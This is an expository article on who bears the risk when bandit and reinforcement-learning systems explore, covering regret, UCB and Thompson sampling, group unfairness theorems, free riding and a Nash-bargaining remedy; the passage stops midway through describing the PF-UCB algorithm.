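# Unfair risk to users when a learning system explores

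## What is exploration, and who pays for it?

In machine learning, a system exploits when it chooses the option that looks best on present evidence, and explores when it chooses a different option partly to learn about it. A system that learns from the people it serves has to do some of each. A news site explores when it shows readers a headline with no track record, and a hospital explores when it runs a trial that changes the odds of assigning each treatment as results come in. Exploration is common in industry. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) lists Uber, the payments firm Adyen and the travel company Expedia among the documented users of one recent exploration method.

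The people who receive a system's untested options bear the losses from exploration, while most of the benefit of what the system learns goes to people who come later. A reader shown an untested headline may waste a minute, but a patient given an untested drug may suffer much greater harm. The mathematical theory of exploration usually treats these losses as a single total. Around 2016, computer scientists began to ask who bears them, a question medical ethicists had raised about clinical trials decades earlier.

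### Learning from one's own choices

A deployed system sees only the outcomes of the actions it chose. Foster and Rakhlin's running example is a doctor, who observes the effects of only the treatments prescribed. A hospital that has always prescribed drug A can have a million records and still have no evidence about drug B. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, describe the same problem in criminal justice, where nobody learns whether an inmate would reoffend unless a court releases that inmate. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, contrasts such problems with investing, where an investor can look up how every stock moved at the end of the day and so can learn about an unfamiliar stock without buying it.

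The standard model of this situation is the bandit problem, named after a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payoffs. In each of $T$ rounds, the system picks one of $K$ options, called arms (such as treatments, prices or routes), and observes the reward for that arm only. In a contextual bandit, the system first sees facts about the person, such as age or location, so it can learn which arms suit which people. Its rule for choosing an arm in each situation is called its policy.

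Reinforcement learning (RL) is learning by trial and error when each action also changes the situations that follow. For example, the dose a doctor gives today affects the patient's condition tomorrow. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a policy paper on RL systems, observes that practitioners often count contextual bandits as a simple form of RL, but stresses that a bandit algorithm cannot plan over long horizons.

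Theorists score an algorithm by its regret, the expected reward lost by not always choosing the best available arm. Write $\mu(a)$ for the average reward of arm $a$, $\mu^*$ for the average reward of the best arm, and $a_t$ for the arm chosen in round $t$. Then

$$R(T) = \mu^* \cdot T - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mu(a_t).$$

Regret is random because the system's choices depend on chance outcomes, so researchers usually analyze its expected value. In a contextual bandit, the best arm can differ from person to person, so regret compares each choice with the best arm for that person. Group regret is the part of the total regret that comes from choices made for members of one group.

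### Three rules for exploring

Suppose a clinic has two treatments. One harms 2% of patients and the other harms 10%, but the clinic does not know these rates. If an unharmed patient counts as 1 and a harmed patient as 0, the average rewards are 0.98 and 0.90.

A greedy algorithm, which always exploits, tries each treatment once and from then on gives whichever has the better average. Suppose the first patient on the safer treatment is among the 2% it harms, and the first patient on the other is fine. The probability of that is 0.02 × 0.90, or 1.8%. The safer treatment now has an average of 0 and the worse one an average of 1. Later harms will pull the worse treatment's average down towards 0.90, but never to 0, so the algorithm never tries the safer treatment again. Over 10,000 patients, about 800 extra people are harmed, and the system has no way to detect the mistake. *A survey on multi-player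 bandits* (2022) states more generally that greedy regret typically grows in proportion to the number of rounds, because one unlucky early draw can permanently stop the algorithm from choosing the best arm.

Epsilon-greedy fixes this by making some choices at random. With a small probability ε, the algorithm picks an arm uniformly at random. Otherwise it picks the arm with the best average so far. Every arm therefore keeps getting some trials, and later results eventually outweigh a bad start. If ε stays fixed, the algorithm keeps exploring at the same rate however much it has learned. Slivkins shows that letting ε shrink roughly as $t^{-1/3}$ keeps total regret to the order of $t^{2/3}$, leaving aside logarithms and the number of arms. He also says the rule's big flaw is that its exploration schedule doesn't depend on results. If the arms are treatments, one that has harmed half of its first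 hundred patients is as likely as any other to be picked in the next exploration round.

The upper confidence bound (UCB) rule does respond to results. For each arm it computes the highest value that is still plausible, and it picks the arm for which that value is greatest. In the version Slivkins presents, after each arm has had one trial, the score of arm $a$ is

$$\text{UCB}_t(a) = \bar\mu_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \log T}{n_t(a)}},$$

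where $\bar\mu_t(a)$ is the arm's average so far and $n_t(a)$ the number of times anyone has received it. The second term is large for an arm with few trials and shrinks as trials accumulate. Take $T$ = 10,000. A treatment with an average of 0.97 over 2,000 patients scores about 1.07, and one with an average of 0.85 over 200 patients scores about 1.15, so the next patient gets the treatment that looks worse. There is no coin flip here at all. Uncertainty alone sends the patient to the less-known arm, and when the uncertainty has gone the exploring stops. Regret grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds in the worst case, and only logarithmically when there is a clear gap between the arms.

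Thompson sampling, the oldest of these rules, comes from William Thompson's 1933 paper, the first on the bandit problem. When outcomes are either good or bad, the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over each arm's true success rate, which starts flat and narrows as results arrive. In each round it draws one random value from each arm's distribution, picks the arm with the highest draw, observes the outcome, and updates that arm's distribution. A person's chance of receiving an arm therefore equals the probability, given the results so far, that the arm is the best one. According to *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012), the algorithm's theoretical behaviour was poorly understood for a long time, and the first proof that its regret grows logarithmically came in 2012.

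### What 500 trials cost, and to whom

Suppose the clinic treats 10,000 people using epsilon-greedy with ε fixed at 10%, and assume for simplicity that the safer treatment already has the better average. About 1,000 people get a random choice, and about 500 of them get the worse treatment. Their risk of harm is 8 percentage points higher than it would be with the safer treatment, so exploration harms about 40 extra people. The regret formula also gives 40, since the expected number of good outcomes is 9,800 under the best policy and 9,760 under this one.

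Suppose the same 500 trials all fall within one group of 1,000 people. This could happen because the operator experiments in a single city or only on new accounts. It can also happen unintentionally, because efficient algorithms run more trials where they have little data.

| Where the 500 trials fall | People | Expected number harmed | Risk per person | Risk added by exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
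| Spread over everyone | 10,000 | 240 | 2.4% | 0.4 points |
| All in one group: its members | 1,000 | 60 | 6% | 4 points |
| All in one group: everyone else | 9,000 | 180 | 2% | none |

The added risk for a member of the group is ten times what it was when everyone shared it. Total harm is the same, and regret is 40 in both cases because the formula sums over rounds regardless of who was in them. The two arrangements differ in each person's ex-ante reward, the reward a person can expect before the system makes its random choice. All 10,000 people have the same ex-ante reward when the trials are spread evenly, even though 500 of them end up with the worse treatment, whereas concentrating the trials gives 1,000 people a lower ex-ante reward than the rest.

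The number 500 also depends on the algorithm. With the same two treatments, the textbook UCB rule would give the worse one to roughly 1,200 of the first 10,000 people, because it allows a wide margin for uncertainty. For Thompson sampling, the figure would be nearer 110, according to asymptotic theory. Over a million people, however, epsilon-greedy with a fixed 10% exploration rate would give the worse treatment to 50,000, and UCB to fewer than 4,000. A long-run regret guarantee can therefore be a poor guide to what happens to the first few thousand people.

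### Four grounds for calling the risk unfair

*Exploring or Exploiting?* (2016), a workshop paper by Sarah Bird, Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Fernando Diaz and Hanna Wallach, brought the question of fairness into this literature. It concerns autonomous experimentation, in which software rather than a researcher decides which experiment to run on which user. The paper grants that computer science has long experimented on users at scale, and that experiments on Facebook and similar platforms had already caused controversy. But it argues that the particular risks of autonomous experimentation had received too little attention, although companies were trying it out on a massive scale and large populations depend on the services involved, such as transport and healthcare. It also warns that some of the common mitigations do not work well on these systems. *The Rise of Autonomous Experimentation*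 (2016), Microsoft's page for the research project behind the paper, goes further and says there had been very little debate, even among scientists, about how such experiments are designed and what they do to individuals and communities.

When presenting the paper, Bird and colleagues set out three principles: respect for persons, which they explain as protecting users' autonomy; beneficence, or minimising risk to users; and justice, a fair distribution of risk. These principles come from the Belmont Report (1979), in which a US national commission set ethical principles for research on human subjects after scandals such as the Tuskegee study. Investigators in that study left poor black men with syphilis untreated to observe how the disease progressed. Applied to learning systems, the principles lead to four different objections, and one can apply to a system even if the others don't.

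The most obvious unfairness is concentrating exploration on one group, as in the lower rows of the table. The first of Chouldechova and Roth's two ethical questions about exploration is when a sub-population bears a disproportionate share of the burden on individuals. Concentration is not always wrong, though. The Belmont Report objects to choosing research subjects for their easy availability or their weak position "rather than for reasons directly related to the problem being studied". The trials have to fall on 1,000 patients if they are the only ones at the clinic with the disease that the new drug treats, but not if they are simply the ones least likely to complain. Spreading the trials more widely may also slow learning, and the total benefit given up to divide the burden more fairly is called the price of fairness.

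A different complaint is that the people who bear the risk gain nothing from what the system learns. The Belmont Report's historical example is the nineteenth-century hospital, where poor ward patients served as research subjects and the improved care went mainly to private patients. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) puts a version of this complaint in economic terms. It describes exploration as an externality that future users impose on the current one, because an algorithm would pass over the action that looks best now only for their sake. A daily commuter whose navigation app tries out a slow road may get the time back next week, but a tourist who uses the app once will not. Applied strictly, this objection would rule out nearly all exploration on one-time users. That seems too strict, because they also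 benefit from what the system learned from earlier users. The objection is strongest for the very first users, who have no such benefit, and for groups who will never see the finished product.

Exploration also raises the question of consent. The Belmont Report asks that subjects take part voluntarily, with adequate information that they have understood. Whether this applies to a learning system depends on whether exploration counts as research or as service, and the report's own distinction does not fit exploration well. It defines practice as aiming solely at the well-being of the individual and research as aiming at generalisable knowledge, but an exploring algorithm pursues both aims at once. The report says that any activity with an element of research should be reviewed. Read literally, this would require an ethics review for every news site that uses an epsilon-greedy algorithm, but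 the commission expressly declined to rule on social experimentation. *Risk Minimization from Adaptively Collected Data* (2021), a technical paper on learning from adaptive experiments, holds that these experiments remain subject to the same requirements as ordinary randomised trials, including informed consent. Online experiments fall far short of this. *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that social media and generative AI constantly experiment on people without the institutional checks that medicine has.

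Finally, there may have been a safer way to learn the same thing. The Belmont Report requires investigators to limit risks to those the research needs and to consider alternative procedures. The clinic does badly on this test. A conventional trial, with a 5% significance level and 80% power, needs only about 140 people on each treatment to tell a harm rate of 2% from one of 10%. The other 360 or so trials of the worse treatment harm about 29 people, and the clinic learns very little from them unless it has reason to think that the harm rates are changing over time. This objection is the easiest to make because it depends only on whether a safer alternative would have worked, and not on how risk ought to be shared.

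### Safe exploration

Researchers in RL and robotics were already searching for such alternatives before 2016. In June of that year, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) made "safe exploration" part of the AI safety agenda by listing it among five research problems about accidents. The term covers methods that keep harm within a stated limit while the system is still learning. The paper argues that the usual rules are not built for this. Epsilon-greedy acts at random and optimistic rules treat the unknown as promising, so neither tries to avoid danger. A cleaning robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Very little prior knowledge is often enough to avoid the worst outcomes. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know almost nothing about them to see that buying a book is safer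 than buying a tiger. The remedies the paper lists include practising in simulation, asking a human before risky actions, and limiting how far the system strays from a baseline policy, which is the existing, trusted way of choosing.

That paper mentions fairness only as a related concern, which it supports but does not pursue. It asks whether the bad consequences of exploring outweigh its long-term value, which again compares totals. A method could pass that test even if all the remaining risk fell on the same thousand people.

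### Fairness to the arms

Much of the work on "fair bandits" protects people other than the system's users. In *Fairness in Learning* (Joseph, Kearns and colleagues, 2016), the arms are people, such as applicants for a loan or a college place, and the lender or college collects the reward. The paper calls an algorithm fair if, with high probability, in every round it gives one arm a greater chance of selection than another only when the first arm's true expected reward is higher. A fair algorithm is therefore very unlikely to favour a worse applicant over a better one, even while it is still learning which is which.

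UCB routinely breaks this rule because it picks an applicant from a little-known population over a better applicant from a familiar one. The algorithm of Joseph and colleagues complies by linking arms whose confidence intervals overlap and giving linked arms equal chances until the data separate them. They prove that with $k$ arms, a fair algorithm may need on the order of $k^3$ rounds before its regret guarantee becomes meaningful, while an unconstrained one needs on the order of $k$. Fairness slows down learning the best policy, even though that policy is itself perfectly fair by their definition.

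When the arms are drugs or driving routes, only the people who receive them have a claim to fair treatment. Raghavan and colleagues make this distinction explicitly. In their setting, nothing scarce is being allocated among users, and the aim is to serve each one as well as possible. Fairness to the arms can conflict with fairness to users. At the clinic, the rule of Joseph and colleagues would give both treatments equal odds until the evidence distinguished them, so half of the early patients would get the more harmful one. Under epsilon-greedy, one in twenty would get it once the safer treatment is ahead. In an online marketplace, both sellers and buyers have claims to fairness, and a new seller can get a fair chance only if some buyer is sent to a seller nobody has tried.

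## Why do efficient algorithms explore on some groups more than others?

An algorithm can explore mostly on one group even when it ignores group membership. To minimise total regret, it needs a certain number of trials of each arm, and regret is lowest when those trials fall on the people who lose least from each one. If the same people lose least every time, they receive nearly all the trials.

### Exploration goes where it is cheapest

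*Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining* (Baek and Farias, 2021) studies this question in a model called the grouped bandit. People arrive one at a time, each from a known group, and each group can use only some of the arms. For example, a drug may be unsafe for people with kidney disease, or a road may not be reachable from every district. The system pools its results, so a trial on a member of one group counts as evidence for every group that can use that arm.

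In the simplest case there are two groups and three arms, and each arrival is equally likely to come from either group. Group A can use arms 1 and 2, and group B can use arms 1 and 3. If arms 1, 2 and 3 have average rewards of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, arm 1 is the worse choice for both groups, but the system has to find that out by trying it.

The number of trials this takes depends on the gap between arm 1 and the best arm. Suppose individual rewards vary around their averages with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise of variance 1. After $n$ trials, the chance that an arm's observed average is off by a gap of $\Delta$ or more is roughly $e^{-n\Delta^2/2}$. A system that runs for $T$ rounds can tolerate a chance of only about $1/T$ of wrongly dismissing the best arm, because that mistake could cost it an amount proportional to $T$. Setting the two equal gives

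$$n = \frac{2 \log T}{\Delta^2},$$

where log is the natural logarithm. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 that, in the long run, no algorithm that does well on every problem of this kind can manage with fewer.

The gap is 0.1 for group A. A system that served only group A would need 200 log T trials of arm 1, each reducing expected reward by 0.1, so the group would lose 20 log T to exploration. The gap is 0.5 for group B, so a system that served only group B would need 8 log T trials. Each would reduce expected reward by 0.5, for a total loss of 4 log T.

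If the two groups share one system, it still needs 200 log T trials of arm 1, because group A's choice is the harder one. Those trials also provide more than enough evidence for group B. The reward lost to exploration depends on which group receives the trials.

| Arrangement | Cost to group A | Cost to group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group has its own system | 20 log T | 4 log T | 24 log T |
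| Shared system, all trials on group A | 20 log T | 0 | 20 log T |
| Shared system, all trials on group B | 0 | 100 log T | 100 log T |

Moving one trial from group A to group B lowers A's regret by 0.1 and raises B's by 0.5, so total regret is lowest when group A receives every trial. Compared with separate systems, a shared system reduces total regret by 4 log T. The entire reduction goes to group B, whose members were already better off because they can use the best arm. Over a million rounds, log T is about 13.8. Group A's regret would be about 276 with or without group B, while group B would avoid the regret of about 55 that it would have had alone.

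The same dependence on the smallest gap appears in work that is not about fairness. *Distributed Bandits with Heterogeneous Agents* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) studies cooperating agents that can each use only some of the arms. Its two algorithms achieve the best possible order of regret, which is log T divided by the gap, summed over the arms. The gap for each arm is the smallest one between that arm and any agent's best arm.

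### How UCB arrives at the same split

UCB produces this division even though its formula doesn't include groups. Baek and Farias explain the result by supposing that the system already knows the averages of arms 2 and 3. The system then gives arm 1 to a member of group A whenever that arm's upper confidence bound is above 0.5, but to a member of group B only when the bound is above 0.9.

At first the bound is high and both groups get arm 1. It typically drops below 0.9 after a few dozen trials, and group B stops getting arm 1. Between trials the bound rises, but very slowly, because the allowance for uncertainty grows only with the logarithm of time. Each time the bound rises above 0.5, the next member of group A gets arm 1, and the extra result lowers the bound again. The bound is therefore very unlikely to return to 0.9.

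Baek and Farias also simulated a case with averages of 0, 0.5 and 0.7. They ran it 500 times for 3,000 rounds each and averaged the results. They used KL-UCB, a refined version of UCB whose formula is almost the same as the textbook rule's for this kind of noise. Group B's regret barely grew after about 200 rounds, so group A did nearly all the exploring from then on.

### The unfairness theorem

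Baek and Farias prove a general version of this result for regret-optimal policies. These policies have the lowest long-run regret, measured as a multiple of log T, that any policy can achieve while also doing reasonably well on every other problem of the same kind. Baek and Farias measure each group's gain from sharing, which is how much lower its regret is than it would be if the group had the best possible system to itself. They call an outcome unfair if some group gains nothing or loses.

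According to the theorem, every regret-optimal policy, including KL-UCB, is unfair in this sense, and the group whose best arm is worst gains nothing. The theorem assumes that each group has a fixed, known set of arms, that the noise is Gaussian with the same variance for every arm, and that no two arms have the same average. It also assumes that one group's best arm is strictly worse than every other group's.

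When an arm is not the best for any group, the group with the smallest gap determines how many trials the arm needs, because its comparison is the hardest. That group also loses the least from each trial, and the proof relies on this coincidence. A regret-optimal policy therefore gives that group all the trials it would have needed alone, and the other groups use the evidence without incurring regret themselves. By contrast, if one group's best arm is better than every other group's, that group incurs no regret on the scale of log T from exploring the arms it shares.

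This is less clearly unfair than the theorem's wording suggests. Group A is no worse off than it would have been alone, so it can only complain that it gets no share of the savings. The arrangement can also easily be defended, because giving arm 1 to someone in group B does five times as much damage. If the arms were drugs, a doctor might refuse to do that merely to even out the totals.

The definition also labels some outcomes unfair when no group has grounds for complaint. Suppose arm 2 has an average of 0.3 instead of 0.5. Arm 1 is now the best arm for group A, so group A's members receive it anyway, and group B learns about it without anyone having to take a worse arm. Group A still gains nothing, so the outcome counts as unfair. But no policy could have helped group A, because nobody in group B can try arm 2. Baek and Farias call this case degenerate because there is no exploration to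 divide between the groups. They also say that whether a designer should correct the imbalance depends on the application, and they offer a remedy based on bargaining theory for designers who want to correct it.

The theorem also describes only the long run, so it gives little information about a system's early rounds. With averages of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, the formula gives about 1,600 trials of arm 1 after 3,000 rounds, but only about 1,500 members of group A will have arrived by then.

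### Warfarin

Baek and Farias looked for the same pattern in medical data. Warfarin is a blood thinner whose correct dose varies up to tenfold between patients, and a wrong dose can do serious harm. They used records of 5,700 patients from nine countries. Doctors had found each patient's correct dose by trial and error. Baek and Farias treated the choice between a low, medium and high dose as a contextual bandit and calculated the long-run regret from exploration, as a multiple of log T, for three racial groups that the paper labels only with letters.

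| Racial group | Cost with its own system | Cost under the regret-optimal policy | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25.6 | 1.9 | 93% |
| Second | 74.8 | 5.6 | 93% |
| Third | 78.6 | 71.1 | 10% |

The third group bears 90% of the remaining loss from exploration. When Baek and Farias divided the patients by age instead, sharing reduced the loss by 70% for patients aged 70 and over (from 78.0 to 23.2), but by only 8% for younger patients (from 164.7 to 151.6).

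These figures come from solving equations, not from running an algorithm that chose doses. The calculation also assumes that a simple statistical model fitted to the records correctly describes which dose suits each patient. Still, it shows that a large imbalance can arise even when every group can receive every dose. In a contextual bandit, the groups differ in their mix of patients, and the regret-optimal policy explores on the kinds of patient for whom exploring adds the least regret. Baek and Farias give no simple rule for predicting which group will be explored on most, so someone running such a system would have to calculate it case by case.

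### Free riding

In these examples, the system lets some groups benefit from exploration done on others. People and organisations that make their own choices can also free ride, by learning from other people's results. *Quantifying the Burden of Exploration and the Unfairness of Free Riding* (Jung, Kannan and Lutz, 2020) considers several decision makers who face the same arms and each pick one in every round. A self-reliant learner uses only its own results, while a free rider also uses somebody else's. The paper's main example is the review site Yelp, where diners can read about restaurants that other people have already tried. It also mentions paid services that let advertisers see where their competitors' advertisements are doing well.

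Jung and colleagues prove that a lone learner must try every arm on the order of log T times if its regret is to stay well below proportional to T on every problem. Its regret therefore grows at least as fast as log T. If either of two conditions holds, a free rider can instead have constant regret, meaning that its expected total loss stays below a fixed number however long it continues.

One condition for free riding is that a self-reliant learner has very probably tried each arm at least $\gamma \log t$ times by round $t$, for a large enough constant $\gamma$, and that the free rider can see the results. The free rider divides time into periods, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each period, it checks the other learner's average result for each arm, then uses the arm with the best average until the period ends. If some arm has had too few trials, the free rider first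 runs the missing trials itself.

The regret stays constant because the free rider's mistakes become rare faster than the periods become long. Period $j$ lasts $2^j$ rounds. By then the free rider has about $\gamma j$ results for each arm, so its chance of settling on a wrong one is roughly $e^{-\gamma \Delta^2 j/2}$, where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the next best. The expected loss in that period is of the order of

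$$2^j \cdot e^{-\gamma \Delta^2 j/2}.$$

When $\gamma > 2 \log 2 / \Delta^2$, this shrinks from one period to the next, and the total loss over all periods is finite.

Under the alternative condition, the free rider can succeed without seeing any results, by using whichever arm the other learner has used most. The condition is that the other learner's actual losses are very unlikely to grow in proportion to time. If its most-used arm were a wrong one, it would have spent at least half its rounds on wrong arms, and its losses would be large. UCB with a standard setting meets this condition, so anyone who can see its choices can copy them with total losses that stay below a fixed limit.

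However, low average regret does not make a learner safe to copy. Jung and colleagues describe a learner that very occasionally spends a long stretch on the arm that looks worst. These episodes are rare enough that its expected regret still grows only logarithmically, but someone who copies its most-used arm no longer has constant regret.

Free riding is harder when people want different things. In the contextual version, each diner gives different weights to features such as noise, decor and vegetarian dishes. A free rider can still have constant regret if its weights are a combination of other diners' weights and those diners have all tried every restaurant often enough. For example, someone whose tastes lie halfway between those of two regular reviewers can average their ratings. The combination must not involve large multiples, because they would magnify the errors in the ratings.

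The free rider also needs to know both the other diners' tastes and how much they enjoyed their meals. Jung and colleagues show that if either is missing, the free rider can have the same logarithmic regret as a lone learner. For example, seeing a stranger keep avoiding a noisy restaurant after one visit helps only someone who knows whether the stranger likes noise. This also suggests that in a personalised system, a small group can't free ride when learning about a characteristic that only its members have. If a rare genetic variant changes how a drug works, other people's results can't show the variant's effect, so the people who have it must do that part of the exploring themselves.

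When agents share their results, one explorer can support any number of free riders. *Collaborating in Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Barnea, Schlisselberg and Mansour, 2026) points out that it is a Nash equilibrium for one agent to learn by the best method for a lone learner and publish its results while the others contribute nothing, meaning that no agent can do better by changing only its own behaviour. The paper's examples include hospitals that pool trial data, where each may prefer to wait for the others to experiment. It also cites a 1999 result by the economists Bolton and Harris that self-interested agents explore too little when all information is shared. Free riding can therefore reduce the total amount learned, as well as divide the burden of exploration unequally.

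To prevent this, Barnea and colleagues propose a scheme in which every participant first reveals which arm it tried in each round, and only those that tried their assigned arm receive the others' results. They prove that following this scheme is also a Nash equilibrium. With UCB as the underlying algorithm and $m$ participants, the bound on each one's regret is about $1/m$ of what it would be for a lone learner. The scheme depends on participants who return round after round and lose something if the others exclude them, so it could work for hospitals but not for one-time users.

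### The two bridges

In the grouped bandit, a regret-optimal policy never leaves a group worse off in the long run than it would be alone. But Raghavan and colleagues show that over a fixed period, the presence of other people can harm a group. In their example, an app directs drivers to a single destination over one of two bridges. The majority, 95% of drivers, can reach only the top bridge. Among the minority, the other 5%, 95% can reach only the bottom bridge and 5% can use either. The app therefore chooses a bridge for only one driver in 400, and all of these drivers belong to the minority.

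One bridge has an average reward of 1/2, and the other's average is lower by $1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the total number of trips. The app has to learn which is better. The same bridge is better for every driver, so any harm to the minority cannot come from a conflict over what counts as a good route.

Suppose the app uses LinUCB, an extension of UCB to contextual bandits that works like ordinary UCB in this example. Because the bridges are so similar, the allowance for uncertainty determines which bridge the app recommends, and drivers who can take either bridge are sent to the one that has had less traffic. That is the bottom bridge when everybody uses the app, but it would be the top bridge if only the minority did.

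With a million trips, the true gap is 0.001. By the end, the top bridge has carried about 950,000 drivers and the bottom bridge about 50,000. The smallest allowance the paper's result permits adds 0.008 to the top bridge's average and 0.033 to the bottom bridge's. The difference is about 25 times the true gap, so it outweighs any evidence about which bridge is better.

Sending these drivers to the less-used bridge is correct in only one of the two cases. Raghavan and colleagues prove that the minority's expected regret grows as follows.

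| | App serves the minority alone | App serves everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Top bridge is better | Constant | Order of $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Bottom bridge is better | Order of $\sqrt{T}$ | Constant |

The majority's presence hurts the minority when the top bridge is better, even though the app has twenty times as much data, and helps the minority by a similar amount when the bottom bridge is better.

Raghavan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always match the lower figure in each row. They suppose that each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, and that each trip either succeeds or fails. They measure how much evidence the whole record of trips can contain using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two hypotheses. The evidence from one trip is proportional to the square of the gap and is at most $7/(2T)$, so the total over $T$ trips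 is at most $7/2$, however large $T$ is. More trips would normally show which bridge is better, but here the gap shrinks as $T$ grows, just fast enough to cancel their effect.

With the evidence limited in this way, every algorithm must sometimes make one of two mistakes. It may send at least half the drivers with a choice over the bottom bridge when the top is better, or more than half over the top bridge when the bottom is better. The chances of these two mistakes must add up to at least $\tfrac{1}{2}e^{-7/2}$, or about 1.5%. Either mistake affects a number of people proportional to $T$, each of whom loses $1/\sqrt{T}$, so the expected loss is of the order of $\sqrt{T}$.

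This makes LinUCB's constant regret less impressive. On either set of drivers, it sends people to the less-used bridge almost regardless of the outcomes, and it does well when that bridge happens to be the right one. The theorem shows that no algorithm can do well in both cases, but it doesn't show that the majority's data are generally bad for a minority. Raghavan and colleagues also prove that these group effects nearly disappear under a greedy algorithm if the users are varied enough.

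The harm in the example is also tiny. Of a million drivers, about 2,500 have a choice, and each loses 0.001 by taking the wrong bridge, so the total loss is at most about 2.5. If a reward of 1 means arriving on time, that is at most two or three extra late arrivals. The proof guarantees a loss of only about 0.005, although the constants in such proofs are rarely meant to be realistic. With 100 million trips, the greatest possible loss would rise to 25, spread over 250,000 people who each lost 0.0001.

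### Does the effect last?

Baek and Farias object to the example on different grounds. They call it somewhat pathological because the gap between the bridges depends on how long the app will run, whereas in reality the gap is a fixed amount. If the gap stays fixed while the number of trips grows without limit, the evidence eventually shows which bridge is better, and the drivers with a choice almost stop losing. The majority's presence can then only help, because it gives the app information about whether the top bridge is worse, which the app would otherwise have to get by sending some minority drivers over it.

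The objection is correct about the long run, but Baek and Farias acknowledge that the minority can still suffer in the early rounds. They set this harm aside because they measure regret as a multiple of log T, and any loss that eventually stops growing, however large, approaches zero on that measure as T grows.

When a system runs for a limited time, the early rounds can take up much of that time. Suppose the top bridge is better by 0.1, a difference any driver would care about, and the app runs for 100,000 trips. With the same allowance for uncertainty as before, LinUCB would keep sending drivers who have a choice of bridge over the worse one for about the first 55,000 trips. Roughly 137 people would take the wrong bridge, for a total loss of about 14. If the minority had been the app's only users, these people would have taken the better bridge almost from the start. An app that closed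 or restarted from scratch after 50,000 trips would never switch them to the better bridge.

In the same example, the majority's data can also help the minority. Over those 100,000 trips, 250 minority drivers have a choice of bridge. If the bottom bridge is better by 0.1, an app that served only the minority would send nearly all of them over the wrong one, and they would lose about 25 in total. If the app also served the majority, they would lose almost nothing. A minority that had no idea which bridge was better would therefore be better off sharing the app with the majority, since it would risk losing 14 to avoid an equally likely loss of 25.

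The unfairness theorem has the same weakness as Baek and Farias's reply to the bridge example, since neither covers what happens before the long run begins. Baek and Farias suggest a finite-time version of their framework as future work. Blanchard and Goyal (2025), in *Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyse the grouped bandit over a fixed number of rounds and judge an algorithm by the highest regret of any group. In their model, every group chooses once in each round and all the results are public.

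How much the groups can share the exploring depends on how far their options overlap. If no two groups share an arm, pooling data doesn't help, and with $K$ arms each, the worst-off group can face regret of the order of $\sqrt{KT}$. If all $G$ groups can use the same $K$ arms, they can divide the exploring evenly, which reduces that regret to the order of $\sqrt{KT/G}$. With 100 groups, that is a tenth of what each would face alone. In most real systems the options partly overlap, and the worst-off group's regret depends on how many groups can use each arm and which of them can try it with little regret.

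## How can groups share the cost of exploration fairly?

Baek and Farias base their answer on bargaining theory, which studies how parties who gain by cooperating should divide the gain. Here the parties are groups of users, and their gain is the regret they avoid by pooling their results. The designer works out what a fair bargain would be and builds it into the algorithm, so the groups don't negotiate themselves.

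### The Nash bargain

The theory starts from a disagreement point, what each party would get if they failed to agree. Baek and Farias use the regret each group would have if it learned alone. In the two-group example, this is 20 log T for group A and 4 log T for group B. They measure each group's gain relative to that point, and under a regret-optimal policy A's gain is zero.

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed four axioms for a fair bargain:

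- **Pareto optimality.** No other possible bargain would make one party better off without making another worse off.
- **Symmetry.** If the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- **Invariance to affine transformations.** Changing the units or the zero point of one party's benefits doesn't change the bargain.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** If some of the bargains that the parties passed over become impossible, they still choose the same one.

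Nash proved that only one rule satisfies all four, provided that the parties can also settle on any mixture of two possible bargains. The rule maximises the product of the gains, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

$$\sum_{g} \log(\text{gain of group } g).$$

The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as a gain approaches zero, so the rule gives every group some gain whenever that is possible. In a grouped bandit, mixtures of two outcomes are not always possible, but Baek and Farias prove that the rule is still the only one that satisfies the axioms.

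In the two-group example, someone has to receive 200 log T trials of arm 1, which costs A 0.1 per trial and B 0.5. Suppose B receives $x$ log T of them. As multiples of log T, A's gain is then $20 - 0.1(200 - x) = 0.1x$, and B's gain is $4 - 0.5x$. The Nash rule maximises

$$\log(0.1x) + \log(4 - 0.5x).$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $1/x = 0.5/(4 - 0.5x)$, so $x = 4$. Group B does 4 log T of the trials and has a regret of 2 log T, while A's regret falls from 20 log T to 19.6 log T.

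The Nash rule gives B only 2% of the exploring because B loses a lot from each trial and has little to gain from pooling. If B did 8 log T trials, it would be no better off than alone, and A would save only 0.8 log T. The rule gives each group half of the most it could gain without making the other worse off than it would be alone.

This answer follows from the axioms. Invariance allows the designer to rescale each group's gain so that its maximum is 1. The two groups' positions are then interchangeable, so their rescaled gains must be equal by symmetry, and Pareto optimality makes each gain one half. Independence of irrelevant alternatives is needed only when the trade-off between the groups isn't a straight line.

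### Dividing the trials while learning

A real system doesn't know the arms' averages, so it can't work out the fair division in advance. Baek and Farias's algorithm, PF-UCB (the letters PF stand for "proportionally fair"), estimates the division as it learns. In each round it does the following:

1. It computes every arm's upper confidence bound and lists the arm with the highest bound for each group.
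2. It treats the current averages as if they were the true ones and solves the bargaining problem. The solution gives each group a target share of the trials of each arm that is nobody's best.
3. When a person arrives, it checks whether the list contains an arm that this person can use and of which the person's group has not yet exceeded its target share. If so, the person gets that arm.
4. Otherwise, the person gets the available arm with the best average.

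In the example, the target shares for arm 1 settle at about 98% for A and 2% for B. The list in step 1 covers all groups, so a member of B can receive arm 1 because the system still needs to learn about it for A.

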